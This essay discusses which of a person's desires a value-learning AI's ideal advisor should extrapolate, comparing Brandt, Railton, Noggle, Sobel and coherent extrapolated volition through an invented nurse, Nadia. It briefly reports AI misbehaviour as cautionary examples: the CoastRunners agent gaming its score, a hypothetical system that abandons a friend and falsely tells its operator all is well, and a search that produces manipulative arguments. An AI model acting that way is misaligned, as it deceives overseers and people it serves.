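# Which of a person's desires an ideal advisor should extrapolate when an AI learns values

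## Background: desires, values and the idea of an ideal advisor

Value learning is the task of having an artificial intelligence (AI) system infer what people value from evidence about them, instead of giving it a fixed goal set in advance. It belongs to the wider field of value alignment, which *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026) describes as the challenge of making autonomous systems act in line with people and their values. Learning values from a person raises a problem that philosophers of well-being have discussed for more than a century. Some of a person's desires rest on mistakes, others are desires the person would rather not have, and it is often unclear which ones show what the person cares about. One family of answers appeals to an ideal advisor, an improved version of the person whose wishes for the actual person determine what is good for that person.

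The case for learning values is that nobody knows how to write them down. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagined a very capable machine with the goal of finding a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the patient. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Adding prohibitions one by one does not help much, because the machine still takes the highest-scoring route that remains open. Programmers also cannot write down by hand how to recognise a cat in a video, so they train a system on examples instead. Value learning tries the same indirect approach. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes its ambitious form, which aims to go beyond imitation and learn a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much people care about them, so that the system can do better for people than they could do for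 themselves. This makes misreadings more dangerous, because a system that optimises for what it has inferred from a person can carry a mistake much further than she, or a system that imitates her, would.

### Words and choices as evidence

Suppose a thirsty man reaches for a glass that he believes holds water but that actually holds bleach. If asked what he wants, he would point to the same glass, so a system that acted on either his words or his behaviour would help him poison himself. He wants water, but has a false belief about what is in the glass. To help him, a system has to separate what he wants from what he believes, replace the false belief with a true one, and work out what he would then reach for.

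Following instructions literally can go wrong even when the speaker has no false beliefs. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recalls King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. A modern counterpart is an AI agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It learned to score highly by circling endlessly, and never finished the race. Following the speaker's intention instead of the literal words would have saved Midas, but it would not help the man with the glass, whose intention is clear but misinformed. Soares adds that people may not know what they intend, for instance when they ask for whatever they would want if they had more knowledge and more time to think.

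Most technical work therefore turns to choices. Economists infer a person's preferences from their choices and call these revealed preferences, and AI researchers have largely adopted the idea. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them. The first figure is rough, since the annotators agreed only about three quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values, but an error of a few percentage points would not change the general picture.

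The usual way to get from choices to preferences is a formula that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out and criticise. It gives the probability that a person makes a choice *c*:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here U is the person's utility function, E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from choice c, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. She chooses at random when β is zero and almost always takes the best option when β is large. A system observes many choices and looks for the U that makes them most probable.

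The formula allows for mistakes, but only random ones. The man with the bleach has not made a random mistake, since he would reach for the glass every time. What a system infers from his reaching depends on whose beliefs it uses to calculate E[U(c)]. It will conclude that he likes bleach if it uses its own knowledge that the glass holds bleach, and that he likes water if it uses his belief that the glass holds water.

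Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that human errors are often systematic. People respond to how a choice is framed, and they weigh losses more heavily than gains. A system cannot learn both a person's errors and her preferences from her behaviour alone, because different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. In the formula, reversing the sign of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged, so a person who reliably pursues what she likes would make the same choices as someone with the opposite preferences who reliably pursues what she dislikes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that even a preference for simpler explanations does not remove this kind of ambiguity. The system therefore also needs some assumption about how people go wrong that is not drawn from their choices.

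Even a correct reading of someone's preferences might be a poor guide to helping her. Gabriel notes that ignorance or addiction can lead people to prefer things that harm them, and that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less than they otherwise would. Approval after the event is no more reliable. Soares describes an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The AI system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend, report that all is well, and use what it saved to improve the operator's life. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second outcome, but would be horrified to learn the truth.

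### Kinds of desire

Philosophers usually discuss these problems in terms of desires, while economists speak of preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The role of belief explains the bleach case, in which a person who wants water reaches for bleach because of a false belief. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, or to things seeming good. The choice of theory matters here because a person can be disposed to get something without finding it at all appealing.

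An intrinsic desire is for something at least partly for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is for something as a means to something else. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the example of someone who wants money for a holiday, wants the holiday in order to relax, and wants to relax in order to feel good. There is little more to say about why the person wants to feel good. A desire can be both intrinsic and instrumental, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep.

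Instrumental desires are easier to correct than intrinsic ones. If the man learns that the glass holds bleach, he stops wanting it, because he wanted it only as a way of getting water. But intrinsic desires can also be ill-informed, so a system can't avoid the problem by ignoring instrumental desires and building on intrinsic ones. The philosopher Heathwood gives an example in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. Someone badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. His desire is intrinsic, because he wants the pie for its own sake, but it is as ill-informed as the desire for the glass.

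Desires also differ in strength. For most theorists, the stronger of two desires is the one a person would act on if she could satisfy only one of them. Strength too is hard to infer from behaviour, because a parent who is sleepy or in low spirits may do less for a child without wanting the child's welfare any less.

A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Harry Frankfurt, who brought the notion into wide use in 1971, thought that the ability to form such desires is what makes us persons. Second-order desires need not be more fundamental than the desires they are about. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives the example of someone who wants to yell at a drunk in the street at night but also wants not to act on that desire. The reason may be an ideal of tolerance, or only a worry that the drunk might throw rocks at the window.

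### Idealisation and the ideal advisor

The standard response to ill-informed desires is idealisation, which means working out what a person would want under improved conditions, such as having true beliefs. Philosophers developed it to repair the desire-fulfilment theory of well-being, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The cherry pie is a counterexample to the simplest form of that theory. Henry Sidgwick suggested that a more promising version would count what a person would desire if she could perfectly foresee, in feeling as well as in thought, what getting it would be like. Many later versions keep this structure but differ in which improvements they require.

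This simple form of idealisation also has a defect, which Heathwood illustrates with an example from James Griffin. If Griffin fully appreciated the taste of caviar, he might want some. But giving him caviar now, before he has acquired the taste, would not necessarily benefit him, because the improved Griffin's wishes suit tastes that the actual Griffin lacks. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed asking instead what the improved person would want for the actual person, given the actual person's tastes and limits. The improved person then serves as an advisor, and could well recommend that Griffin eat something else.

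To consult such an advisor, an AI would need a way to construct one. Extrapolation is the procedure for working out, from a person's present mind, what she would want under idealisation. Gabriel points out that this takes the system beyond what it can observe, because it has to pass the preferences it finds through some corrective filter, and someone has to choose the filter.

### An invented example

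An invented person, Nadia, will make the alternatives easier to compare. Nadia is a nurse who looks after her sick brother and wants him to do well for his own sake. She values honesty and wants money. She craves cigarettes but wishes she did not. She would love to sing on stage, but she thinks the wish is frivolous and seldom mentions it. She also wants to move to a night job because she mistakenly believes it pays more than her present one.

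An AI assistant that relied on Nadia's behaviour might conclude that cigarettes matter to her and that singing does not. If it relied on her words, it would help her apply for the night job. Her wish for the job resembles the man's wish for the glass, and would presumably end if she learned the truth about the pay. Information would probably not end her craving for cigarettes, because she already knows what they do to people.

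### Which desires to use, and how to correct them

The job and the cigarettes raise two questions that discussions often conflate: which desires go into the extrapolation, and how the procedure then corrects them. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, lists restrictions that philosophers have placed on the desires that count. The list mixes the two questions, since it includes idealised desires alongside second-order desires, desires about oneself, and desires about one's life as a whole. "Second-order" picks out some of the desires a person already has, while "idealised" describes a desire after correction. A theory can select desires or correct them, and can do either without the other. Heathwood's own theory only selects, because he rejects idealisation and counts only those actual desires in which a person feels a genuine attraction to the thing.

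For Nadia's night job, the outcome depends on the method of correction, and for her craving it depends almost entirely on whether the procedure includes the craving. Her wish to sing shows that these two choices can also affect each other. A procedure that leaves out any desire the person disapproves of will leave out the wish to sing. But Nadia's disapproval might rest on a mistake, perhaps a belief that her brother would resent the time she spent singing. If the procedure corrected her beliefs before selecting among her desires, it could keep a wish that it would have left out by selecting first.

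A theory of what a person's good consists in differs from a procedure that an AI could run. The desire-fulfilment theory and its ideal-advisor version are theories of this kind. Such a theory has to give the right result in every possible case, so philosophers can reject it because of one strange example. It can, however, refer to "all the relevant facts" without explaining how anyone would collect them. A procedure has to run on the evidence and computing power available, but it can be useful despite an occasional wrong answer if its errors are small and reversible, just as a route planner can be useful without always finding the shortest route.

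A procedure also has dangers that a definition does not. Soares considers a system that searches for moral arguments its operator would accept on reflection. Among people, persuasive arguments are often valid, but a very powerful search might find invalid arguments that are almost irresistible. Asking the operator to judge them would not help, because hearing such an argument could corrupt the operator's judgement. An objection to an ideal-advisor theory may therefore not rule out a related AI procedure, and a theory may be impossible to run safely even if every objection to it can be answered.

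A theory of well-being and an AI that learns values can also have different aims. In one of Heathwood's cases, two friends both want the last slice of pizza, and one claims to be full so that the other can have it. She gets the outcome she prefers but still gives something up. Nadia may likewise give up a good deal to care for her brother. A theory of her well-being has to count that as a loss to her, while an assistant acting on her behalf would presumably help her look after him anyway.

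### The five answers

The fully informed advisor treats all of Nadia's desires as open to correction and asks what she would want for her actual self if she had full and vivid knowledge. Another approach keeps her core desires fixed, meaning the lasting concerns that help make her who she is, and corrects peripheral desires, such as whims and chosen means, in light of them. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and were more as it wished to be, so wishes like Nadia's to be rid of her craving would influence the result. Heathwood's view counts everything she feels a genuine attraction to, however trivial she may think it. In inverse reward design (IRD), a machine learning technique, an AI treats the goal she states as evidence about the goal she had in mind, given the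 situation she stated it for.

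## Correcting every desire: the fully informed advisor

One way to deal with ill-informed desires is to expose all of a person's desires to the facts and see which remain. The philosopher Richard Brandt developed a version of this in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), in which a person repeatedly brings to mind the relevant facts about something she wants, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter. Brandt called the process cognitive psychotherapy, though Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, points out that it keeps only the parts of real therapy that work through facts and logic. Brandt left out rewards, relaxation exercises and the therapist's prestige because each could bring in someone else's values. He called a desire rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it, and irrational if it would not survive.

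Nadia's wish for the night job fails this test, but her craving for cigarettes might pass it. Brandt accepted that some desires take hold so early in life that no amount of information will remove them, and he classed these as rational. Sennett objects that an alcoholic's drinking then passes the test even if he has lost his family and his job. Adding a third category, for desires that facts neither strengthen nor weaken, would avoid calling Nadia's craving rational. But her love for her brother might well belong there too, so the new category would not help an AI system decide which of the two to act on.

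### What the advisor wants for the actual person

Railton set out the exact form of his ideal advisor in *Moral Realism* (1986). Take a person, A, and give her unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full knowledge of her body, mind, history and circumstances. She becomes A+, who never errs in choosing means to her ends. A+ then tells us what she would want A to want, supposing that she were to find herself in A's actual condition. These answers identify A's objective interests, and something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of them. (Railton is defining what is good for a person, which he keeps apart from what is morally good.)

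His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help, so he would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids.

The advisor's wishes for its own life would be a poor guide, because many of a person's needs come from the limits that idealisation removes. Railton notes that A+ has no wish for more information, because it already has it all, but would want more if it were in A's place. A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by the user crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up the starting times, but her fully informed self has no reason to, because she already knows them.

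Tastes differ too, as in Griffin's case of the caviar. Railton's advisor is supposed to allow for this, but Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that Railton's account does not explain how. If an advisor wanted leisure for herself and toil for her actual self, we would suspect her of ill will and would not conclude that toil was good for her actual self. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent makes the definition circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which is what the theory is meant to define. Shemmer proposes instead that the advice must be something the actual person could, at least in principle, reasonably accept. The designers of an AI system could accept a circular definition, but they would still have to give the system some standard for turning the advisor's preferences into advice for someone else.

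### How each correction invites the next

In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle (1999) argues that once a theory corrects some desires, it is hard to limit the corrections. He starts with the simple view that people are better off whenever they get something they want and revises it to fit a series of ordinary cases.

Suppose someone wants a wrench only because he falsely believes it will do a certain job. Getting the wrench doesn't help him, so the theory has to discard desires that rest on false beliefs. Cathy doesn't want a cat, but only because she wrongly thinks she is allergic to cats. She has no mistaken desire to discard, so the theory has to add the desire she would have without the false belief. Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat, although one would make him much happier. He believes nothing false about cats, but if Cathy's error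 should not count against her having one, it is hard to see why Dave's ignorance should count against him. The theory now has to include whatever people would want if they had full information.

Even a fully informed person may not want something that would be good for him. Noggle imagines believing his more cultured friends when they tell him that opera would enrich his life, and still having no desire to go. He might acquire the desire by hearing some opera, so the ideal advisor needs experience as well as facts. The advisor also needs training, since some tastes take time to develop. A person may also be too shy to enjoy being a singer or too impatient to appreciate being a parent, but might find either life immensely rewarding if that trait changed. If it is a mistake not to want something because one lacks facts, experience or training, it seems to be a mistake not to want it because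 of one's character, so the advisor must have the right character too.

It is unclear what the right character would be, because no test picks out correct personality traits in the way that truth picks out correct beliefs. Noggle remarks that a life of meditation might appeal to him if he became more spiritual, and that he might leave philosophy for business school if he became more worldly. To choose between these without already assuming what makes a life good, an advisor would have to consider every option from the standpoint of every personality, education and ideology the person could acquire. Every desire is then open to correction. Nadia's care for her brother would count only if it still prevailed after the advisor had considered her life from the standpoint of all the people she could become, including some who care nothing for him.

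Railton's own advisor, A+, is changed less, gaining knowledge and better reasoning but no new character. In the comments on a blog post, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), its author and a commenter discuss whether knowledge alone could change A+'s deepest desires. The author reports that Railton, when asked, said more or less that it could, but finds this puzzling. He imagines that human psychology worked so that learning all the facts about snails made people want to count blades of grass for its own sake. Nothing about snails is a reason to count grass, so the new desire would seem to be a quirk with no authority. The commenter replies that a defender could accept this odd result and add that people probably aren't built like that.

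Information could also change desires in more ordinary ways than in the snail example, still without giving a reason for the change. Railton hoped to reach A+ through a long series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly definite effect on what the person wants. He conceded that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he called a big "if". So an AI might determine what the simulated Nadia ends up wanting by choosing what to tell her first.

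There is still a good case for correcting even the desires a person has built their life around. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. He would stop caring about it in this way if he knew. His concern would be just as mistaken if he had organised ten years of his life around it.

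Sobel (2009) offers a possible stopping point in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, a reply to critics who see no good reason to prefer idealised desires to actual ones. He argues that the advisor should be informed so that she accurately understands what each option would be like. This justifies the corrections for the wrench, the cats and the opera, but only part of the correction for shyness. How much a shy person would enjoy singing after losing her shyness is a fact about one of her options, so the advisor should know it. But she can know it without adopting the bolder person's outlook and judging everything else by it. Noggle limits the corrections in another way, by holding a person's central concerns fixed.

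### Whether the advisor has any authority

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a fully informed advisor may be too different from a person to settle what is good for her. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand fully how this feels to them, but if the woman has none, the wishes of an empathetic advisor may not move her. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it. Mark Johnston had made a similar point in 1989, in a passage that Noggle quotes. A person who is told that an ideal observer's evaluation differs from her own can answer "So what?" without showing contempt for reason or value.

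That answer would be absurd from the man about to drink bleach. Railton explains why such advice usually matters. Someone who wonders whether a thing she wants is really good for her tends to suspect that she has missed a fact or has not thought clearly, so learning that she would still want it with full information partly settles the doubt. Rosati partly agreed. According to Shemmer, she allowed that the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, provided that the informed standpoint addresses the concerns that made someone seek it. But a worry about missing facts is no reason to consult someone with a different personality. If an advisor told Nadia that she would leave her brother to others if she were more worldly, she could reasonably reply, "So what?"

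A recent variant of this objection is weaker. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) describes David, who is miserable in a foreign country and does not know about a music festival near his apartment. Idealised David might become a music lover and want the actual David to go, even though the actual David has no feeling for music and would not enjoy it. Railton can reply that the advisor must consider the tastes David has and those he can acquire, so the advisor would not want him to go if he would be bored all evening.

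Rosati also complained that the theory identifies a person with her current motives, and so leaves no room for ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answered that such ideals are themselves among a person's motives. Nadia's advisor could then consider her wish to be free of cigarettes as well as her craving, although this does not settle which should prevail. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only where "full information" means everything there is to know. An advisor who knew only as much as the person was capable of knowing would remain more like her, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept such an advisor. That seems a sensible limit for an AI too, at least when it advises a person on what to care about, though it would be a bad limit for advice about facts such as what is in the glass.

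### Sobel's four objections

Even if the advisor's authority were secure, perhaps no one could do the job. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) concluded that the whole approach is unworkable. In the LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author set out four of his objections and ask whether they also threaten coherent extrapolated volition, which would likewise consult improved versions of people.

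Sobel's first objection is that there are too many voices. People change, so idealising Nadia at twenty and at fifty may produce advisors who disagree. Choosing one looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to weigh one advisor's preferences against another's.

Sobel's next two objections concern how the advisor learns about the lives she has to compare. Sobel thinks that some lives can be judged only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life may leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The advisor would then do best to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. The second objection is that suddenly remembering a life, alongside a great many others, may be very different from living it, so the advisor could still misjudge it. The third is that the process might drive her insane. Requiring the advisor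 to be sane may not help, since anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for her might also go insane.

Norlin reports a related doubt from Rosati. An advisor who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness would have to be so psychologically adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that this shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine.

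The fourth objection is that an advisor used to perfection may find the actual person's life so limited that she would be better off dead. People might judge their own lives this way after an accident that caused severe mental damage, because they would compare life afterwards with life before. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* reaches a similar result by a different argument. Suppose that A's strongest desire is to die if she ever becomes less intelligent than she was. A+ shares this desire. Becoming as limited as A would be a catastrophic decline for A+, so she would want to die if she found herself in A's place, even though A has lost nothing. The post suggests two repairs. A+ could keep A's abilities as the standard and want only to be no less intelligent than A, or she could consider what to want supposing that she is A and always has been.

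### Modelling lives without living them

Sobel's advisor is a person who experiences things firsthand. An AI system could instead build a model of Nadia, predict how different lives would go for her, and compare the predictions. Railton's theory allows this. He held that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear liquids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus's wishes only reflect those facts. He wrote that one could do without the imaginary advisor if one had a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs.

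Yudkowsky pointed out in the comments on crazy88's post that the problems with amnesia disappear if a procedure surveys predicted lives. The procedure retains the information from each life, so there is no sudden flood of memories to distort its judgement, and no one who might go mad.

In reply to the fourth objection, Yudkowsky suspects that the advisor's gloom comes from the human habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses from one's present position, with losses typically weighing about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains. Experimenters can exploit this habit to make people's preferences circular, so any procedure meant to produce consistent preferences has to replace the habit with a ranking of the outcomes themselves. If the procedure also has an accurate model of Nadia, it will account for how much she would enjoy a modest improvement and will not treat her ordinary life as a terrible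 loss. This seems right, but only if designers make that replacement. If they just simulated a much cleverer Nadia and asked for her opinion, the danger would return. Another commenter suggested that the advisor should recommend raising the person to the advisor's own level instead of recommending death, but Nadia might reasonably say "So what?" to that as well.

The objection about too many voices still stands. crazy88 and the co-author recommend a parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom, in which simulated versions of a person from different times and along different paths of development vote and trade with one another. Yudkowsky called it the best model available. The parliament does produce an answer, but the answer depends on which versions are included. crazy88 and the co-author warn that if most of the lives open to someone would drive her mad, choosing members at random could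 leave the decision to mad versions of her. One commenter also asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when people do not accept it as the final word on conflicts between people. An AI, unlike a theory of well-being, could choose to act only where nearly all the versions agree and leave the other decisions to Nadia.

Sobel's claim that some lives have to be experienced to be judged also still poses a problem, in a different form. A rough model of a person might miss whatever makes a certain life worth living, but a very detailed one might itself be a conscious person, created only to answer a question. To avoid this, Yudkowsky wanted the models to be abstract, but he admitted that he had no good idea how a procedure without experiences could correctly value the experiences of others.

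He did question whether living a life makes someone the best judge of it. If Yudkowsky were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but the actual Yudkowsky does not want an AI to treat that predicted enthusiasm as a reason to give him heroin. On his proposal, the system predicts the craving without adopting it, then judges it by his present values, including his views about which new desires he would like to acquire and satisfy. The reasoning that led from the wrench to the opera gives no way to distinguish opera from heroin, because experience produces a strong new desire in both cases. Judging by his present values, Yudkowsky can welcome a love of opera and reject an addiction.

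If we accept this reply, we can't correct every desire at once, because we must keep some present values to judge the rest. Yudkowsky doesn't crave heroin now, so he can appeal to his present values as a whole. But Nadia already craves cigarettes, and a system that judged her possible futures by everything she wants today would use the craving itself to help decide whether she should keep it.

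## Holding core desires fixed and correcting the rest

In Noggle's theory of well-being, only Nadia's core desires would be used to judge her other desires, so her craving would not count in deciding whether it should be kept. Noggle thinks philosophers arrive at the all-knowing advisor because they model desire on belief, and so suppose that the best position for forming either is one with all the evidence and no particular point of view. But what makes one person well off may do nothing for another, whereas what is true is true for everyone. Someone can set aside her own point of view to find out whether a glass holds bleach and lose nothing, but if she sets aside everything she cares about to find out what would be good for her, there is no longer any particular person whose good she is looking for.

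Theories that leave a person's desires uncorrected, like those that correct them, have to say how much the person may change before the satisfied desires stop being relevant to him. A defender of actual desires could say that Dave, the lonely man who has never thought of getting a cat, already wants companionship, and that a cat would benefit him by satisfying that desire. Noggle replies that wanting one thing is not the same as wanting another thing that amounts to it. Someone who does not know that Venus is the morning star may ask to see Venus and complain when a friend wakes her at dawn to see it. The defender therefore has to accept that Dave can benefit from something he does not want, and say how far this can go. A man who would like a minor political career could have one by converting to racism and rising through the Ku Klux Klan, but it is hard to believe that the conversion would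 be good for him just because it satisfied his ambition. Noggle looks for the limit in the structure of the mind.

### The network of the self

The philosopher W. V. Quine described a person's beliefs as a web, with simple truths of logic and arithmetic near the centre. Noggle also places near the centre the convictions, often religious or political, that people live by. A convinced Marxist and a firm defender of capitalism will interpret the same strike differently, because each fits new information to what they already believe. Giving up such a conviction can disturb a mind almost as much as giving up the belief that 2 + 2 = 4.

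Desires form a similar network, in which a few core desires, together with beliefs, support many peripheral ones. Core desires tend to be general, in that a person could satisfy them in many ways. Combined with beliefs about how to satisfy them, they lead to more specific desires, and eventually to desires to do particular things. Suppose Nadia wants money mainly to pay for her brother's care. Her desire for his welfare, together with her belief that money would help, supports her wish for a better-paid job. Her false belief about the pay then leads her to want the night job, and her belief that applications close tomorrow leads her to want to fill in a form this evening.

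Noggle thinks some core desires, such as those for food, love, self-esteem, achievement and pleasure, are probably innate in everyone. Others differ from person to person, and include values such as honesty and loyalty, and what the philosopher Bernard Williams called projects, such as raising a family or fighting oppression. A person treats a core desire of this second kind as an end in itself and bases much of her other motivation on it. She cannot imagine giving it up without imagining a change in who she is. Whims, passing moods and beliefs about what is in front of her are at the edge of the network. They change all the time, and the core affects them much more than they affect it.

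How strong a desire feels can differ greatly from how central it is in this network. *Well-Being and the Priority of Values* (Raibley 2010) describes a diner who wants the waiter to bring some ketchup and feels this desire unusually intensely, whereas people often feel their long-term goals only faintly. It also discusses Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor painful but gives people an extremely strong desire every morning for another injection. If the benefit of satisfying a desire depended on its intensity, anyone with a reliable supply could greatly improve her life by becoming addicted. In Noggle's network the new desire would be marginal, because it supports no other concern and the addict could lose it without becoming a different person. Nadia's craving is also marginal, however strong it gets, while her concern for her brother may go unfelt through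 a busy shift and still explain most of what she does.

### The monk and the neo-Nazi

Noggle says that a hypothetical situation preserves a person's "integrity" if and only if it preserves the concerns, attitudes and other mental states that constitute her self. This psychological notion does not settle the metaphysical question of whether someone who has changed drastically is literally the same person.

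He imagines two people he might have become, a Jesuit monk and a neo-Nazi. Either could be the same physical being as the present Noggle, but neither would share the concerns that now make up his identity. If he learned that he was going to become the neo-Nazi, he would be extremely distressed, and he would regard his future self with disgust. Yet the all-knowing advisor would have to consult the neo-Nazi as well. Noggle's argument for excluding both men runs roughly as follows:

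1. Satisfying a desire makes a person better off only if the desire is hers in a way that makes its satisfaction matter to her.
2. A desire is hers in that way only if it reflects, or at least responds to, her deepest concerns.
3. A desire that she could have only by losing those concerns does not respond to them.
4. So the only desires that can count towards her well-being are ones she could have without losing those concerns.

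Desire theories appeal to people because they fit the idea that well-being must matter to the person who has it. To move from this idea to core desires, Noggle observes that people relate to their desires in different ways. They repudiate some and would hardly recognise themselves without others. A desire can therefore occur in someone's mind without being hers in the sense that matters.

The argument excludes the monk and the neo-Nazi for the same reason, which does not depend on the merits of their ways of life. If someone were already a neo-Nazi, the same argument would exclude the tolerant man he might become. Noggle accepts that evil people may flourish by satisfying evil desires, but he suspects that most of them also have good core desires that such a life frustrates.

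### What to correct and what to leave

Peripheral desires often depend on beliefs about how to serve core desires. When those beliefs are false, a person can get what she wants and still fail at what she cares about. On this view, an ideal advisor should therefore correct her peripheral beliefs and desires while leaving her core desires as they are.

An assistant that followed this rule would take Nadia's concern for her brother as given, correct her false belief about the pay, and work out what she would then want. She would no longer want the night job or want to fill in the form, but she would still want more money, because that desire never depended on the mistake. She might then want something she has not considered, such as a senior post on the day shift or a carers' allowance she has never heard of. The assistant would not ask whether a more worldly Nadia would leave her brother to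 others.

This rule still allows most of the corrections that motivated the all-knowing advisor. People can learn that they are not allergic to cats, or acquire a taste for opera, without changing their core desires. Shyness is harder to classify, because it is a minor inconvenience for some people but shapes the whole lives of others.

Nadia could not easily answer "So what?" to advice of this kind, because it appeals only to the facts about pay and to what she already wants for her brother. Noggle doubts that an all-knowing advisor could persuade her in any case. Someone who has honesty as a core value believes that honesty really is valuable, so she will expect a perfect judge to agree. If someone told her the judge disagreed, she would probably not believe it.

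Noggle also thinks his limit keeps the answers definite. We can predict what Nadia would want if she knew the true pay by changing one belief and keeping everything else that produced her wishes. But predicting what Noggle would want as a monk requires removing much of what now produces his wishes, and it is unclear what would be left. He might have become a strict or gentle monk, a scholar or a missionary. He compares this to guessing what he would want after a lobotomy without knowing which parts of him it would leave intact.

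This is a good argument against large changes, but a fixed core does not guarantee a single answer even when the changes are small. Core desires are general, and a person may serve them equally well in several ways. Tiberius, who bases well-being on a person's values in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, holds that nobody has one best life, only a set of possible lives that fulfil their values to roughly the same degree. The senior post and the carers' allowance might be equally good for Nadia's brother, in which case an assistant could tell her about both and let her choose.

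### Values and cares

Noggle suggests that his distinction between core and periphery explains other philosophers' contrast between a person's values and her mere desires. Watson drew this contrast in *Free Agency* (1975), where he pointed out that what a person "most wants" may be either what she desires most strongly or what she values most. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees anything good in doing so. On Watson's view, such an urge doesn't count at all when they weigh what to do, so other considerations don't have to outweigh it.

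We cannot tell whether a desire expresses a value just from what it is a desire for. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because eating is pleasant, or because she wants to be well nourished. Watson holds that the difference lies in where the desire comes from, or in its role among the person's other desires and ends, and to that extent he agrees with Noggle. But for Watson, valuing something also involves judging it good. A woman might organise her whole life around winning her father's approval without judging it worth having. Her desire would be part of the core as Noggle defines it, but Watson would not count it as a value.

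Harry Frankfurt (2005) looks instead to whether a person accepts the desire. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, he argues that a desire by itself gives a person no reason to act, only the problem of whether to identify with it, which gives it some place among his priorities, or to treat it as an intruder and give it none. Suppose a father suddenly finds that he wants to kill his beloved son. That firing his pistol would kill the son gives him no reason to fire it, not even a weak reason that his love outweighs. Frankfurt thinks the father's present attitude to the desire is what counts, however he came to have it. Acceptance is usually effortless and may be no more than weary resignation, so people identify with a great many desires without noticing.

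A person can accept a desire without caring about its object. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Frankfurt's *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt wants an ice cream cone simply for the pleasure of eating it, but this does not mean he cares about eating ice cream. He also distinguishes caring about something from thinking it intrinsically valuable. An AI system therefore could not identify a person's core desires just by tracing each desire back to something the person wants for its own sake, because the person might not care about that thing.

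Young children and people with Alzheimer's disease care about things, although they may be unable to step back and assess their own desires. Agnieszka Jaworska made this point in *Caring and Internality* (2007) and concluded that caring requires neither reflection nor evaluation. Her argument gives Noggle some support, since a concern could hold together much of a person's mental life even if she had never examined it. It also implies that an AI system should not discount a person's cares just because she cannot explain or defend them.

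On Raibley's account, a person values something when she has a favourable attitude towards it, such as desire, enjoyment or love, and stably identifies with that attitude. Identifying with an attitude typically means that she does not experience it as alien, is wholehearted about it, and takes it to justify what she does. How much a value matters depends on the intensity of the attitude, which plays no role in Noggle's network, as well as on the stability of the identification. Raibley also holds that a person does not genuinely value something if thorough ignorance of its nature sustains her attitude. Alfred's devotion to the robot that he mistakes for a puppy could become part of his core on Noggle's account, but it would probably fail this test.

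A further requirement, from Raibley's *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (2013), is that people benefit from the realisation of a value only when they contribute to it through their own activity. If an AI assistant took over all of the brother's care and did it well, it would satisfy Nadia's desire that he do well, but on this view she would gain little directly. The requirement seems too strong if it implies that his recovery would do nothing for her unless she had helped to bring it about. Still, Nadia plausibly also cares about looking after him herself, and a system that recorded only her desire for his health would miss this.

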